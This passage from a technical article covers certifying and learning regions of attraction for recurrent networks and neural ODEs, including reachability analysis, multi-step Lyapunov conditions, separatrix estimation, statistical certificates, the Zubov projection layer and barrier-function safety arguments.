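After two steps of growth, the smaller disc covers about as much as the larger disc does with none. A weak certificate can therefore be good enough if we run the network a little longer.

No finite number of steps covers the whole region of attraction, because every state in the larger disc has x₁ − x₂ of at least 0.037, and this difference at most doubles per step. For example, a state where the difference is one millionth needs at least 16 steps to reach the disc.

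To test whether a state belongs to Sₖ, we only need to run the network from it for k steps. If the trajectory enters S, the simulation proves that it converges, which a run that merely ends near p would not. The proof must allow for rounding. A step at most doubles an earlier error, so ten steps in double precision leave an error of around 10⁻¹³, far less than the 0.28 by which (0.537, 0) lies inside the disc.

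Preimages can also reveal parts of the region of attraction that are not connected to S. Take the map F(x) = 5x²(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which has attractors at 0 and 0.724. The interval [0, 0.2] is a certified region for 0, since F(x) < x for every positive x below 0.276. Its preimage consists of [0, 0.228] and [0.956, 1]. The true region of attraction of 0 consists of the states below 0.276 and those above 0.937, so enlarging a single interval around 0 would miss the states near 1.

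### Sending a whole set forward

Safety claims usually concern a set of starting states, so running the network from one state at a time is not enough. For each number of steps, reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the network can reach from the starting set in that many steps. If one of these sets lies inside S, every starting state converges.

The box with x₁ between 0.85 and 0.95 and x₂ between 0.55 and 0.65 lies outside the certified disc. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron's pre-activation between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second's between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state therefore has x₁ between 0.462 and 0.604 and x₂ between −0.100 and 0.100. The farthest corner of this new box is 1.168 from p, so the entire starting box is in the region of attraction.

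Boxes can also grow when the true set shrinks. Suppose a linear map rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies lengths by 0.8. The image of a square is a smaller, tilted square, but the upright box around it is 13% wider than the original square. If we replace the set with its enclosing upright box at every step, the box is 3.4 times its original width after ten steps, while the true set has shrunk to about a tenth of its original width. The over-approximation accumulates because each step treats the whole previous box as reachable.

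Polytopes, which are sets bounded by flat faces, avoid this problem because they can tilt with the map. They are exact for ReLU networks, but each neuron whose pre-activation changes sign within a polytope splits it into two pieces that the next step maps differently, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

In 2020, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues used polytopes to analyze a network trained on a decision task (*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*). The task imitates an experiment in which people or animals watch moving dots and report whether most drift left or right. The network had seven state neurons and ran for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 of response. Zhang and colleagues asked whether it always chose the correct direction when every piece of evidence lay within a given range. They tested 30 ranges, with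 a time limit of 100 minutes each.

Plain propagation, with interval bounds where they sufficed, settled 23 ranges. Merging neighbouring polytopes into their convex hull, and undoing the merger if the result was too coarse, raised this to 25. The best method settled 27 by looking for a polytope that is forward invariant for every allowed input and whose states all lead to an acceptable response. Once the reachable set enters such a polytope, it need not be followed further.

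A certified region could save work in the same way and, unlike an invariant polytope, would also prove convergence. The decision property only requires the output to stay on the correct side during the last steps.

In the three ranges that the polytope methods failed to settle, the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps. NNV, a toolbox that represents the sets differently, settled each of these ranges in about half a second. However, its approximate mode was too coarse for five of the eight hard ranges on which the invariant method succeeded. Zhang and colleagues note that their results are sensitive to numerical errors in the software they used, so their positive answers are not fully rigorous proofs.

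Others have tried to avoid following the network step by step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, 2020) used invariants to reduce verifying a recurrent network to verifying one without recurrence, and reported that this was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Tran (2023) encoded the link between successive hidden states as constraints on the reachable set, but the number of sets in an exact analysis still grows exponentially.

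### Decrease over several steps

A function V may fail the decrease condition only because it rises briefly before falling. Squared distance does this for the linear map with matrix [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]] from the section on quadratic certificates. But six steps of this map shorten every deviation, so the same V proves convergence if we require it to fall over six steps rather than at each step.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a weighted version of this idea. Let x₁, …, x_M be the M states that follow x. They require

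(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and the weights σᵢ are positive and average at least 1. The certified region S is again the part of a box B where V is below a level ρ. The condition has to hold at every x in S, and the next M states must all stay in B.

Trajectories converge because the weighted average of V over the next M states is at most (1 − κ)V(x), so at least one of those states has V at most (1 − κ)V(x). That state is in S, so the same argument applies from there. The trajectory therefore returns to S at least once every M steps, and V goes to zero along these returns. The states between returns also converge to p, because F is continuous.

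S no longer has to be forward invariant, since a trajectory may leave it for up to M − 1 steps. The trajectory stays in B during that time, so if some states are dangerous to pass through, we have to check B for them and not only S.

With constant weights that average exactly 1, the condition gives an ordinary Lyapunov function. For M = 2, define U(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(F(x)). One step changes U by (σ₁/2)V(x₁) + (σ₂/2)V(x₂) − V(x), which is the quantity that the two-step condition makes negative. The benefit comes from using the network's dynamics to build a more complicated function than V.

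Long and colleagues construct a different function, with a smaller factor on the second term, and their proof wrongly drops a positive term. For example, if V is 1, 4 and 0.1 at three successive states, their pendulum weights, σ₁ = 0.4 and σ₂ = 1.6, give a weighted average of 0.88 for the last two values, so the two-step condition holds for a small κ. With a factor of 0.1, which their formula allows, the function still rises from 1.4 to 4.01. With the factor 0.8 from the formula for U, it falls from 4.2 to 4.08. The error does not affect the convergence argument above.

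They trained a controller and V together for each M and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. The certified regions had these volumes:

| System | States | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, but the other two grew by only about 10%. Some of the gain may come from better controllers, since each M had its own. Verification took longer because the program had to bound several future states at once.

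A linear example isolates the effect of the proof method, because the controllers are the same in each comparison. The system is x → 2x + u, and the controller chooses u to minimize the sum of future costs x² + u², discounted by a factor γ per step. This controller stabilizes the system exactly when γ > 1/3. A function built from the expected cost and a quadratic term can certify stability for γ > 0.809 with the one-step condition and for γ > 0.623 with two steps. Longer horizons bring the limit closer to 1/3.

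### Reading a coverage figure

The coverage of a certified region depends on the set in which we measure it. In the two-neuron network, the largest certified ellipse has more than twice the area of the disc of radius 1.328. But much of the ellipse lies outside the square, so inside the square it covers only about 51% of the true region, compared with 75% for the disc.

Volume is also a poor guide to the size of the smallest disturbance that pushes the state out of the certified region. The larger disc misses a quarter of the true region in the square, yet its radius is 98% of the distance from p to the separatrix. The two measures differ much more in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 98% of another ball's radius has only 13% of its volume, so a certified region can cover very little of the true region and still guarantee nearly the largest possible margin.

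If we don't know the true region, we can estimate coverage by drawing random states and running the network from each until it enters a certified region around some attractor. Of the states that reach S, the fraction that started in S estimates its coverage. With 10,000 such states and a coverage of 75%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. Undecided runs, which end before reaching any certified region, tend to start near the separatrix, so leaving them out makes the coverage look higher than it is.

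### Tracing the separatrix back from a saddle

To find where a certified region falls short, we need to locate the separatrix. In the two-neuron network, this is the line of states that converge to the saddle at the origin. The linearization at the saddle gives the direction of a short segment there, and taking preimages of that segment traces the rest of the line.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* follows the same principle in larger networks. A ReLU network is linear in each piece of its state space where no ReLU input changes sign. The method has four steps:

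1. Find a saddle and the eigenvectors along which it attracts. They span the separatrix within the saddle's own piece.
2. Sample points on this part and apply the inverse of F until they reach neighbouring pieces.
3. Fit a flat or curved surface to the points in each new piece.
4. Repeat from the new pieces.

One test used a 15-unit network trained on a two-choice decision task, with ReLUs on only six of the units. The attractors for the two choices were about 0.34 and 0.32 from the traced boundary, so changing either decision took a push of about that size. Another test used a 25-unit network trained on voltage recordings from a brain cell. This network had a fixed point representing the cell at rest and a cycle of 38 states representing regular firing. The boundary was about 1.2 from the fixed point and at least 2.3 from the cycle.

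The paper checks the traced surfaces by following trajectories from sampled points and measuring how close each one gets to the saddle, relative to its starting distance. The score is the fraction of random states whose relative distance is larger than that of every sampled state on the surface, minus the median relative distance for the surface states. The 15-unit network scored about 0.95 and the 25-unit network about 0.76, out of a maximum of 1. These scores describe typical accuracy, so a small part of the surface could still be wrong or missing.

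The method also assumes that F is invertible. The paper encourages this during training by penalizing negative determinants of the Jacobian, because F is invertible when the determinants in neighbouring pieces have the same sign. Applying the penalty to 1% of the pieces made F almost fully invertible. If someone else trained the network, adding the penalty would change the network we want to audit. A plain layer F(x) = ReLU(Wx + b) is never invertible, even when W is invertible, because it sends every state with only negative pre-activations to zero. The networks in the paper avoid this problem by adding a linear term outside the ReLU.

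If the map is not invertible, the boundary can have disconnected parts. In the one-dimensional example above, the unstable fixed point 0.276 and its second preimage 0.937 both bound the region of attraction of 0. A method that follows a single inverse would miss one of them.

Other gaps can arise when the search misses a saddle or when too few sampled points cross into a neighbouring piece. Each additional ReLU can also double the number of pieces, although trained networks tend to use only a small fraction of them.

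### Functions that vanish on the separatrix

*Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* instead trains a neural network ψ to be zero on the separatrix. For a system dx/dt = f(x), the exact function satisfies

∇ψ(x)·f(x) = λψ(x), with λ > 0,

so ψ grows exponentially along every trajectory unless it starts at zero. This makes ψ a Koopman eigenfunction, a function that the dynamics only multiply by a changing factor. At a saddle, f is zero, so ψ must be zero too. If ψ is continuous, it must also be zero at every state that converges to the saddle. Otherwise its size would grow along the trajectory while the state approached a point where ψ is zero.

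For dx/dt = x − x³, one solution with λ = 1 is ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at the boundary x = 0 and infinite at the attractors, 1 and −1. The infinite values are unavoidable because if ψ were finite and continuous at an attractor, it would be zero there, and the exponential growth would force it to be zero throughout the attractor's region of attraction. A neural network with finite outputs can therefore only approximate a useful solution.

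The equation also has solutions that miss part of the separatrix. Multiplying a solution by a different constant in each region of attraction gives another solution, and if one of the constants is zero, the new function vanishes on that entire region. To discourage this, the training loss includes a term that favours a zero average for ψ, which pushes ψ towards opposite signs in different regions.

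When there are several boundaries, a single solution may vanish on only some of them, so the paper trains several functions and combines them. In a three-unit network with four attractors, two functions each captured a different boundary.

Training requires states near the separatrix, which the paper finds by bisection. Simulating the network from the midpoint of the line segment between two attractors shows which attractor it reaches, and therefore which half of the segment contains the crossing. The search then repeats on that half. Twenty rounds locate the crossing to within about a millionth of the segment's length, but this gives only one point on a surface that may have dozens of dimensions. The training samples come from around such points, so the estimate is least reliable far from them.

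The largest test used a 64-unit network that stores one bit. The paper simulated the network from 100 points on each of several random curves between its two attractors to find where the curves crossed the boundary. These crossings agreed closely with the zeros of ψ. Minimizing |ψ| together with the distance from a chosen state also gave pushes across the boundary that were shorter than the distance to any crossing on the curves. Such a push is a useful test of a claimed safety margin, because a simulation can confirm that it changes the decision.

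### Classifiers trained on simulated labels

If we can simulate a network, we can label sampled states by the attractor they reach and train an ordinary classifier to predict the labels. Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, run such a classifier several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and treat states where the predictions disagree as likely to be near the boundary between basins of attraction. They then train a generative model to produce more states like these, which can be used to start new simulations.

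The classifier may be uncertain about a state because it is near the boundary or because there was little training data nearby. Crabtree and colleagues point out that the classifier can also be confidently wrong. If one region of attraction supplies most of the training states, the classifier tends to assign it states that belong to the others.

They keep the most uncertain 10% of states, whatever the true boundary looks like. For the two-neuron network, the separatrix is a line without width, but even a perfect ranking of states by distance to it would produce a band about 0.14 wide. Keeping a smaller percentage gives a thinner band but leaves fewer states for training the generative model.

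One of their tests applies Newton's method for finding roots to z³ − 1, where z is a complex number. The three roots are attractors whose regions are separated by a fractal, a boundary with detail at every scale. They trained the classifier on 40,000 labelled states, evaluated it on 160,000 and kept the 16,000 it was least certain about. The generative model produced states similar to these, with an average nearest-neighbour distance of 0.0115. This distance does not measure how far the uncertain states were from the true boundary.

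### Fractal boundaries

A certified region remains valid even if the region of attraction has a fractal boundary, since the proof concerns only states inside the certified region. However, a fractal boundary makes the rest of the region of attraction much harder to cover. Preimages of the certified region still fill it eventually, but they add ever smaller pieces in more and more places.

If the boundary has fractal dimension D in an n-dimensional state space, the fraction of states within a small distance ε of it is roughly proportional to εⁿ⁻ᴰ. A smooth boundary has D = n − 1, so halving ε halves this fraction. With D = n − 0.1, we have to make ε about a thousand times smaller to halve it. In that case, measuring the starting state more precisely barely improves our predictions of where the network will settle.

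All three ways of estimating the separatrix work poorly when it is fractal. A classifier and a neural eigenfunction both smooth out detail finer than their networks can represent. Tracing the boundary back from a saddle can still produce points on it, but flat or simply curved pieces can't describe the folds between those points. It is more practical to certify a region well away from the fractal boundary and treat the remaining states as undecided.

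### Statistical certificates

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from testing random states. If N independent states all satisfy a condition, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/N of the sampled set. Long and colleagues tested fixed controllers this way. For a cart that had to swing a pole upright, a million sampled states all satisfied a 20-step condition, which limits failures to about three in a million. The result applies only to the distribution they sampled from, and the test excluded a ball of radius 0.5 around the attractor.

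*SCORE* tries to bound the maximum of V's rate of change in the region outside a separately certified core, rather than the fraction of failures. It runs many random searches that climb towards high values of this rate, with noise added at each step. It then divides the results into blocks, keeps the highest value in each, and fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end point, which estimates the true maximum. Resampling the block maxima gives an upper confidence limit on this estimate, and the region passes if the limit is negative and the fitted distribution matches the data.

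The stated confidence level holds only under several assumptions. The searches must have run long enough for their samples to follow a particular stationary distribution, in which higher values are more likely. A finite run generally cannot confirm this, and the test of fit does not detect a peak that every search missed. The blocks must also be large enough for extreme value theory to apply. The paper therefore calls the result a conditional certificate.

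The theory also requires the maximum to occur at only finitely many states. Even simple systems can violate this. For dx/dt = −x with V = |x|², the rate of change of V is −2|x|², which reaches its maximum at every point on the surface of the excluded core.

In high dimensions, the estimate also depends on a long extrapolation. If the peak is quadratic in N dimensions, the fitted distribution should in theory have a shape parameter of −2/N. For N = 500, this is −0.004, which puts the distribution's upper end above the location parameter by 250 times the scale parameter. If the fit returned −0.005, that distance would fall to 200 times the scale parameter. A small error in the shape parameter could therefore make the estimate negative when the true maximum is positive.

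On the two-state Van der Pol oscillator, exact SOS verification certified 95% of the true region. *SCORE* accepted 83% with the same polynomial V, at a confidence level of 99%. It accepted only 37% with a simpler V trained in the paper, so most of the gap between 37% and 95% came from the choice of V.

The method also finished within ten minutes on a 500-dimensional system, at a nominal confidence level of 99.99%, while SOS reached 20 dimensions in the same time. But the 500-dimensional system was linear, so its eigenvalues alone determine whether every state converges. The test shows that the computation is feasible at that size, but not how accurate the bound would be for a recurrent network with hundreds of neurons.

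## Training networks whose region of attraction is known

The methods so far take a trained model and search for a function V that proves something about it. If we can still train the model, we can instead build it around V so that the decrease condition holds for any weights. Most of this work concerns neural ODEs, differential equations dx/dt = f(x) in which f contains a neural network. The attractor is usually at the origin.

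### Projecting the vector field

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train two networks together. One produces a nominal vector field f₀ and the other a Lyapunov function V. The final model must satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x)

for a chosen α > 0. At any given x, this confines f(x) to one side of a plane. If f₀(x) is already on the correct side, the model uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the smallest correction moves it along ∇V until it reaches the plane. Setting f = f₀ − c∇V and requiring equality gives c = (∇V·f₀ + αV)/|∇V|², so one formula covers both cases:

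f = f₀ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f₀ + αV)/|∇V|².

V then falls at least as fast as e^(−αt) along every trajectory. Every state converges to the origin, even before training, when the weights are random.

The formula divides by zero if ∇V vanishes anywhere except at the origin. Manek and Kolter prevent this by building V from a network that is convex in its input and adding a small term ε|x|². They also offer a version that first warps the input with an invertible function, so that sublevel sets need not be convex. In that version, the term ε|x|² can create a second minimum where a warped sublevel set curves back towards the origin, although they claim that V has no minimum except the origin.

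Manek and Kolter tested the method on a damped chain of eight pendulums. An unconstrained network's error kept growing during the simulation, while the stable model's error eventually fell because both the model and the real chain come to rest. They also generated video from a 320-dimensional state. Without the stability constraint, the state soon diverged and the video froze.

*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) adapts the idea to recurrent maps. If the nominal next state y has V(y) > βV(x), for a chosen β < 1, the model multiplies y by βV(x)/V(y). Since V is convex and zero at the origin, this scaling reduces V to at most βV(x).

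### What global convergence rules out

A model that converges from every initial state can't represent a bounded region of attraction. For example, in the system dx/dt = −x + x³, the origin attracts exactly the states with |x| < 1. If f₀ has learned this equation perfectly, the projection with V = x² and α = 0.2 leaves f₀ unchanged up to |x| = 0.949 and replaces it with −0.1x beyond that. At x = 2, the real state moves away from the origin at speed 6, but the model's state moves towards it at speed 0.2.

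A different V would not help. At x = 1.1 the true velocity is 0.231, pointing outwards. Any model that converges to the origin from there must have an inward velocity at that point, so its error there is at least 0.231. Harting and colleagues describe the same conflict in higher dimensions. The boundary of a region of attraction consists of whole trajectories, so the true field runs along it, while the projection adds an inward push of about αV/|∇V|. A small α or a steep V makes this push small at the boundary, but the true field beyond the boundary may still point outwards.

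In the two-neuron network, the projection for recurrent maps would remove one of the two decisions. If V is the squared distance from p and β = 0.99, the projection moves the state −p to −0.98p, so −p is no longer a fixed point, and further steps bring the state to p.

Contracting models have the same limitation. A recurrent map is contracting if it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a constant ρ < 1. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states that a contracting system with fixed dynamics has exactly one equilibrium, which attracts every state exponentially fast.

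*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes a flexible class of contracting models. A mapping turns any vector of unconstrained parameters into weights that satisfy the contraction condition, so the model stays contracting throughout training by ordinary gradient descent. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review, also covers a continuous-time version, and *R2DN* (2025) proposes a more scalable class. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions for contraction, which allow more weight matrices and therefore more expressive models.

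A contracting model still has no permanent memory. If two runs receive different inputs and then the same input for k steps, the difference between their states shrinks to at most ρᵏ times what it was when the shared input began. For ρ = 0.9 and k = 100, that is less than 0.003%. A network with several attractors can keep such a difference indefinitely, because the two runs can settle at different attractors. Lambrechts and colleagues report that preparing networks to have many reachable attractors before training greatly improves learning.

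Some constructions do allow several attractors, but they don't determine which states converge to which one:

- *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) uses a weaker condition, under which areas shrink but lengths need not. Every bounded trajectory then converges to the set of equilibria.
- *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs* (2024) lets V have several local minima.
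- Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, pull each coordinate towards a target that depends on the state. If the targets always lie in a box, trajectories that start in the box stay there. They need not settle, however, because the same form can also represent a cycle.

### The Zubov projection layer

Harting, Johansson, Tarbouriech and Barreau replace the inequality of Manek and Kolter with an equation. Their model has three trainable parts: a vector field f₀ that is zero at the origin, and two functions V and ω that are zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. In addition, ∇V must not vanish anywhere else. Let v = ∇V/|∇V| be the direction in which V rises fastest. The layer removes the whole component of f₀ along v and inserts a prescribed one:

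f = f₀ − (v·f₀)v − ω(1 − V²)v.

The first two terms together are perpendicular to ∇V, so only the last one changes V:

∇V·f = −|∇V| ω (1 − V²).

This is a version of the Zubov equation from the section on neural Lyapunov functions. The field f₀ determines how the state moves along the level surfaces of V, while V and ω determine how fast it crosses them.

To see that the region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1, we can rewrite the equation in terms of 1 − V:

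d(1 − V)/dt = |∇V| ω (1 + V) · (1 − V).

The rate of change of 1 − V is proportional to 1 − V itself, so 1 − V can't change sign. If a trajectory starts with V < 1, V therefore stays below 1. V also keeps falling along the trajectory, and its sublevel sets are bounded, so the trajectory converges to the origin by the Lyapunov theorem. If a trajectory starts with V ≥ 1, V never falls below 1, so the trajectory can't reach the origin, where V is zero.

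Unlike Manek and Kolter's projection, this layer can represent dx/dt = −x + x³ exactly. With V = x² and ω = |x|/(1 + x²), the formula gives −x(1 − x²), and the set V < 1 is the true region of attraction, |x| < 1. At the boundary, V is constant under both the layer and the true dynamics.

The model's region is the set of states where V < 1, so one evaluation of V is enough to decide whether a state is in it. For a box of states, we only need an upper bound on V that is below 1, which is much easier to prove than a decrease condition because it doesn't involve the dynamics. Harting and colleagues set V(x) = |g(x) − g(0)|²/2, where g is a network with limits on how much it can stretch or compress distances. If g stretches no distance by more than a factor L, the region is guaranteed to contain every state within √2/L of the origin.

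### The approximation theorem

A guarantee like this would be of little use if it restricted the model too much. The universal approximation theorem shows that the layer can come as close as we like to any system that satisfies three assumptions:

1. The true field f has continuous first derivatives, and continuous derivatives up to third order near the origin.
2. The origin is an equilibrium.
3. All eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts.

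For any ε > 0 and any closed and bounded set that lies inside the true region of attraction and has the origin in its interior, some choice of f₀, V and ω brings the model's field within ε of f throughout the set.

The proof starts from an exact solution. Let U(x) be the integral of |x(t)|² along the true trajectory from x, and set V = tanh(U) and ω = |x|²/|∇V|. Since U falls at the rate |x|², V falls at the rate (1 − V²)|x|², which is the rate built into the layer. Small errors in f₀, ∇V and ω then cause only a small error in f. This is hardest to show near the origin, where a small error in ∇V can completely change its direction. But f also goes to zero there, and the assumptions keep |f|/|∇V| bounded, which limits the effect.

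The theorem assumes that the networks used for each part can approximate every function of the required kind. This is true for f₀, but it is an open question for the architectures that Harting and colleagues use for V and ω, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the models in their experiments. It also proves only that good parameters exist, not that training finds them.

### Training and experiments

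The training data are trajectories of the true system, not labeled by whether they converge. The main loss compares true and predicted trajectories that start where V < 1. Two further terms move the boundary of this set. The first lowers V at the starting state of a recorded trajectory that starts outside the set and later enters it. The second raises V at the starting state of a trajectory that starts inside and leaves.

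Harting and colleagues tested the method on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator at two parameter values and on a model of two connected electric power machines. In the table, accuracy is the fraction of test states for which the estimated region correctly predicts whether the true system converges. Precision is the fraction of states in the learned region that converge under the true system. The last three columns give the mean relative error of predicted trajectories for the new model and two baselines, Manek and Kolter's model and a port-Hamiltonian network, which loses energy by construction.

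| System | Accuracy, learned V | Accuracy, SOS | Precision, learned V | Error, Zubov layer | Error, Manek and Kolter | Error, port-Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.988 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.603 | 2.920 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.979 | 0.848 | 0.993 | 0.524 | 0.571 | 22.243 |
| Power machines | 0.965 | 0.648 | 0.967 | 0.162 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

At μ = 3, the mean error is hardly better than that of Manek and Kolter's model, but the median is 0.078, compared with 0.653 for theirs, so a few badly predicted trajectories account for most of the mean. On the power system, Manek and Kolter's model has the lower median as well, at 0.002 compared with 0.014. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to this system's field makes it globally stable, so requiring global convergence reduces accuracy only slightly.

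The comparison with SOS needs some care because the SOS method used the system's equations, or a Taylor expansion for the power system, while the neural model had only trajectories. The SOS polynomials also seem to do worse here than in the paper they come from. Judging by the published scores, they cover about 82% of the true region at μ = 1 and 51% at μ = 3, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 94% and 71%. The learned regions are still larger, at about 97% and 94%, but the advantage at μ = 1 may be slight.

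### What the guarantee covers

The region is exact for the learned model, but only experiments can show whether it matches the region of the system that produced the data. On the power system, 3.3% of the test states in the learned region do not converge under the true dynamics. The model does converge from those states, so this result is consistent with the theorem. A proof about the true system would also need a bound on the model's error.

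Outside the region, where V > 1, the layer makes V rise at every moment, so the model can't have an equilibrium or a cycle there, and every trajectory goes off to infinity. If we trained such a model on a system with two stable decisions, p and −p, and centred it on p, it would have no attractor at −p. The layer allows a bounded region of attraction, but the model still can't hold a memory in several stable states. Harting and colleagues leave multiple equilibria to future work, as well as learning the equilibrium's position, which the user currently has to know in advance.

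All three test systems have only two state variables. The layer should scale well, since it needs little more than the gradient of V. Locating the boundary is harder, because trajectories must start close to it on both sides, and uniform samples cover it poorly in many dimensions. Globally stable models avoid this problem and have been useful in much larger systems. In *Let the Dynamics Flow*, for example, Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026) applied stability constraints to a generative model of a chemical system with 1,682 state variables.

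### From the differential equation to a recurrent map

A computer simulates a differential equation in steps, so the program that actually runs is a recurrent map, and its region of attraction can be smaller. Consider

dx₁/dt = −(1 − |x|²)x₁ − 5x₂, dx₂/dt = −(1 − |x|²)x₂ + 5x₁.

The Zubov layer can produce this system with V = |x|², so the region of attraction is the open disc of radius 1. The forward Euler method replaces x with x + hf(x), where h is the step size. Each step multiplies |x|² by

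(1 − h(1 − |x|²))² + 25h².

With h = 0.01, this factor is below 1 only for |x| < 0.935, so the region shrinks to a disc of that radius. With h = 0.05, the radius is 0.604, and with h = 0.1, the origin is no longer an attractor. The state circles the origin, and each straight step carries it slightly outwards.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues note that stability in continuous time does not generally carry over to the discretized system, and they give separate conditions for forward Euler. *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) shows a learned model that settles under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method but oscillates under forward Euler with the same step size. A small enough step preserves stability for the globally exponentially stable models in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). For a model with a Zubov layer, a small enough step preserves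 convergence from any set V ≤ c with c < 1, but the step must shrink as c approaches 1.

The choice of integrator also affects what the model learns. *ResNet After All?* (2020) found that training with too large a step produces a network that works only as a discrete map. In *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025), Lu and Tsai fitted a neural ODE to a damped pendulum with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. The model matched the samples, but an accurate solution of the learned equation swung more and more widely. Smaller steps or a higher-order explicit method don't always help, so Lu and Tsai recommend the implicit midpoint rule. A Zubov layer rules out this instability at the origin, though the integrator can still distort the rest of the fit.

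If the deployed program takes large steps, it is safest to treat the program as a recurrent map and verify the box condition for that map, using the learned V as the candidate. In the example above, V = |x|² certifies the whole disc that remains at each step size.

### When to build the guarantee in

Building the region of attraction into the model makes sense when we can still choose the architecture, the process has one known resting state, and we have good trajectory data on both sides of the region's boundary. A good example is a model of a small physical process that a controller uses for planning. If the real process converges from every state of interest, a globally stable or contracting model is simpler and has worked in far higher dimensions.

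Auditing is the only option when the weights are already fixed or the task requires several attractors. Training a stable copy of the network doesn't remove the need for an audit, but the copy's V can be a good candidate for a verifier to check under the original map.

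## From a certified region to a safety claim

A certified region tells us where trajectories end up. A safety claim concerns every state along the way, in a system that may differ from the model. The argument that connects the two has four premises:

1. The initial state lies in a set S.
2. S is forward invariant.
3. S contains no unsafe state.
4. The map in the proof describes the system that actually runs.

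If all four hold, the system never reaches an unsafe state. None of them involves convergence, which we need only if the claim also includes a return to the attractor.

### What fails without each premise

Suppose a device acts on the decision value d = x₁ − x₂ of the two-neuron network, and any value below 0.5 is unsafe because the device can no longer distinguish the two options. At the attractor p, d is 1.915. A deviation of length r lowers d by at most √2·r, so d is at least 0.901 everywhere on the certified disc of radius 0.717. Trajectories that start in the disc never leave it, so this bound holds at every step.

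On the disc of radius 1.328, the floor is only 0.037. Every trajectory from this disc converges to p, but some start with an unsafe decision value, so premise 3 fails. The largest disc that meets the limit of 0.5 has a radius of about 1.0.

A trajectory can also start and end safely but be unsafe in between. The state (10, 9) has a decision value of 1 and converges to p, but its decision value drops to 0.007 after one step and stays below 0.5 for seven steps. So a proof that this state converges to p would not show that it is a safe starting state.

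Without premise 2, a trajectory can leave S and reach unsafe states outside it. For example, the trajectory that started at the corner of the box in the first section left the box.

Premise 1 is easy to check if we can read the network's state directly. If a sensor gives the state only to within 0.1, the measured state must lie within 0.617 of p to guarantee that the true state is in the disc of radius 0.717. The proof does not cover runs that start outside S, so the system needs a fallback for them.

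Premise 4 fails when the model misrepresents the system. For example, with the power-system model of Harting and colleagues, some states in the learned region did not converge under the true dynamics.

### Safe domains of attraction

The safe domain of attraction of p contains every state whose trajectory converges to p and stays in an allowed set at every step. A network W trained on the Zubov equation that Serry and colleagues adapted to forbidden sets gives a candidate, and they prove a region in three stages:

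1. Take a quadratic V from the linearization and use bounds on the map's second derivatives to find a level c₁ at which the ellipsoid is certified and contains no forbidden state.
2. Raise the level to c₂ by checking that, wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂, the state is allowed and V falls by at least some ε > 0 in the next step.
3. Choose levels w₁ < w₂ of W. Check that the set W ≤ w₁ lies inside the ellipsoid V ≤ c₂, which must itself lie inside the set W ≤ w₂. Wherever W is between w₁ and w₂, check that the state is allowed, the next state is still in the box under study, and W falls by at least ε.

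W can fall by ε only finitely many times before it drops below w₁. Every trajectory that starts in the box with W ≤ w₂ therefore reaches the ellipsoid without entering a forbidden state, and then converges.

| System | States | Forbidden set | c₁ | c₂ | dReal, time for W | α,β-CROWN, time for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | one disc, radius 1/4 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 402 s | 358 s |
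| Two power machines | 2 | two discs, radius 1/8 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 3,491 s | 295 s |
| Two generators | 4 | none | 1.34 | 140.6 | none within 7 days | verified, time not given |

In both two-state examples, c₂ equals the smallest value of the published V on the edge of a forbidden disc, so the ellipse grew until it touched an obstacle. A sublevel set of W can bend around the obstacle, and the plotted neural regions are larger than the ellipses, though the paper gives no areas. The four-state example has no forbidden set, so the only evidence for obstacle avoidance comes from the two-state examples. The method also assumes no disturbances.

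All three systems are discretized differential equations, and the proof covers only the states at the time steps, so a physical trajectory could clip the edge of an obstacle between two steps. This problem doesn't arise for a recurrent network, which has no states between steps.

### Barrier functions

If the claim is only that the system avoids unsafe states, a barrier function is enough. This is a function h that is at least zero on a set C and negative outside it. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, use the discrete-time condition

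h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), for some α with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Whenever h(x) is at least zero, h(F(x)) is too, so C is forward invariant. If C also contains no unsafe state, premises 2 and 3 both hold. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h doesn't have to change steadily in one direction, so trajectories in C may circle or wander forever.

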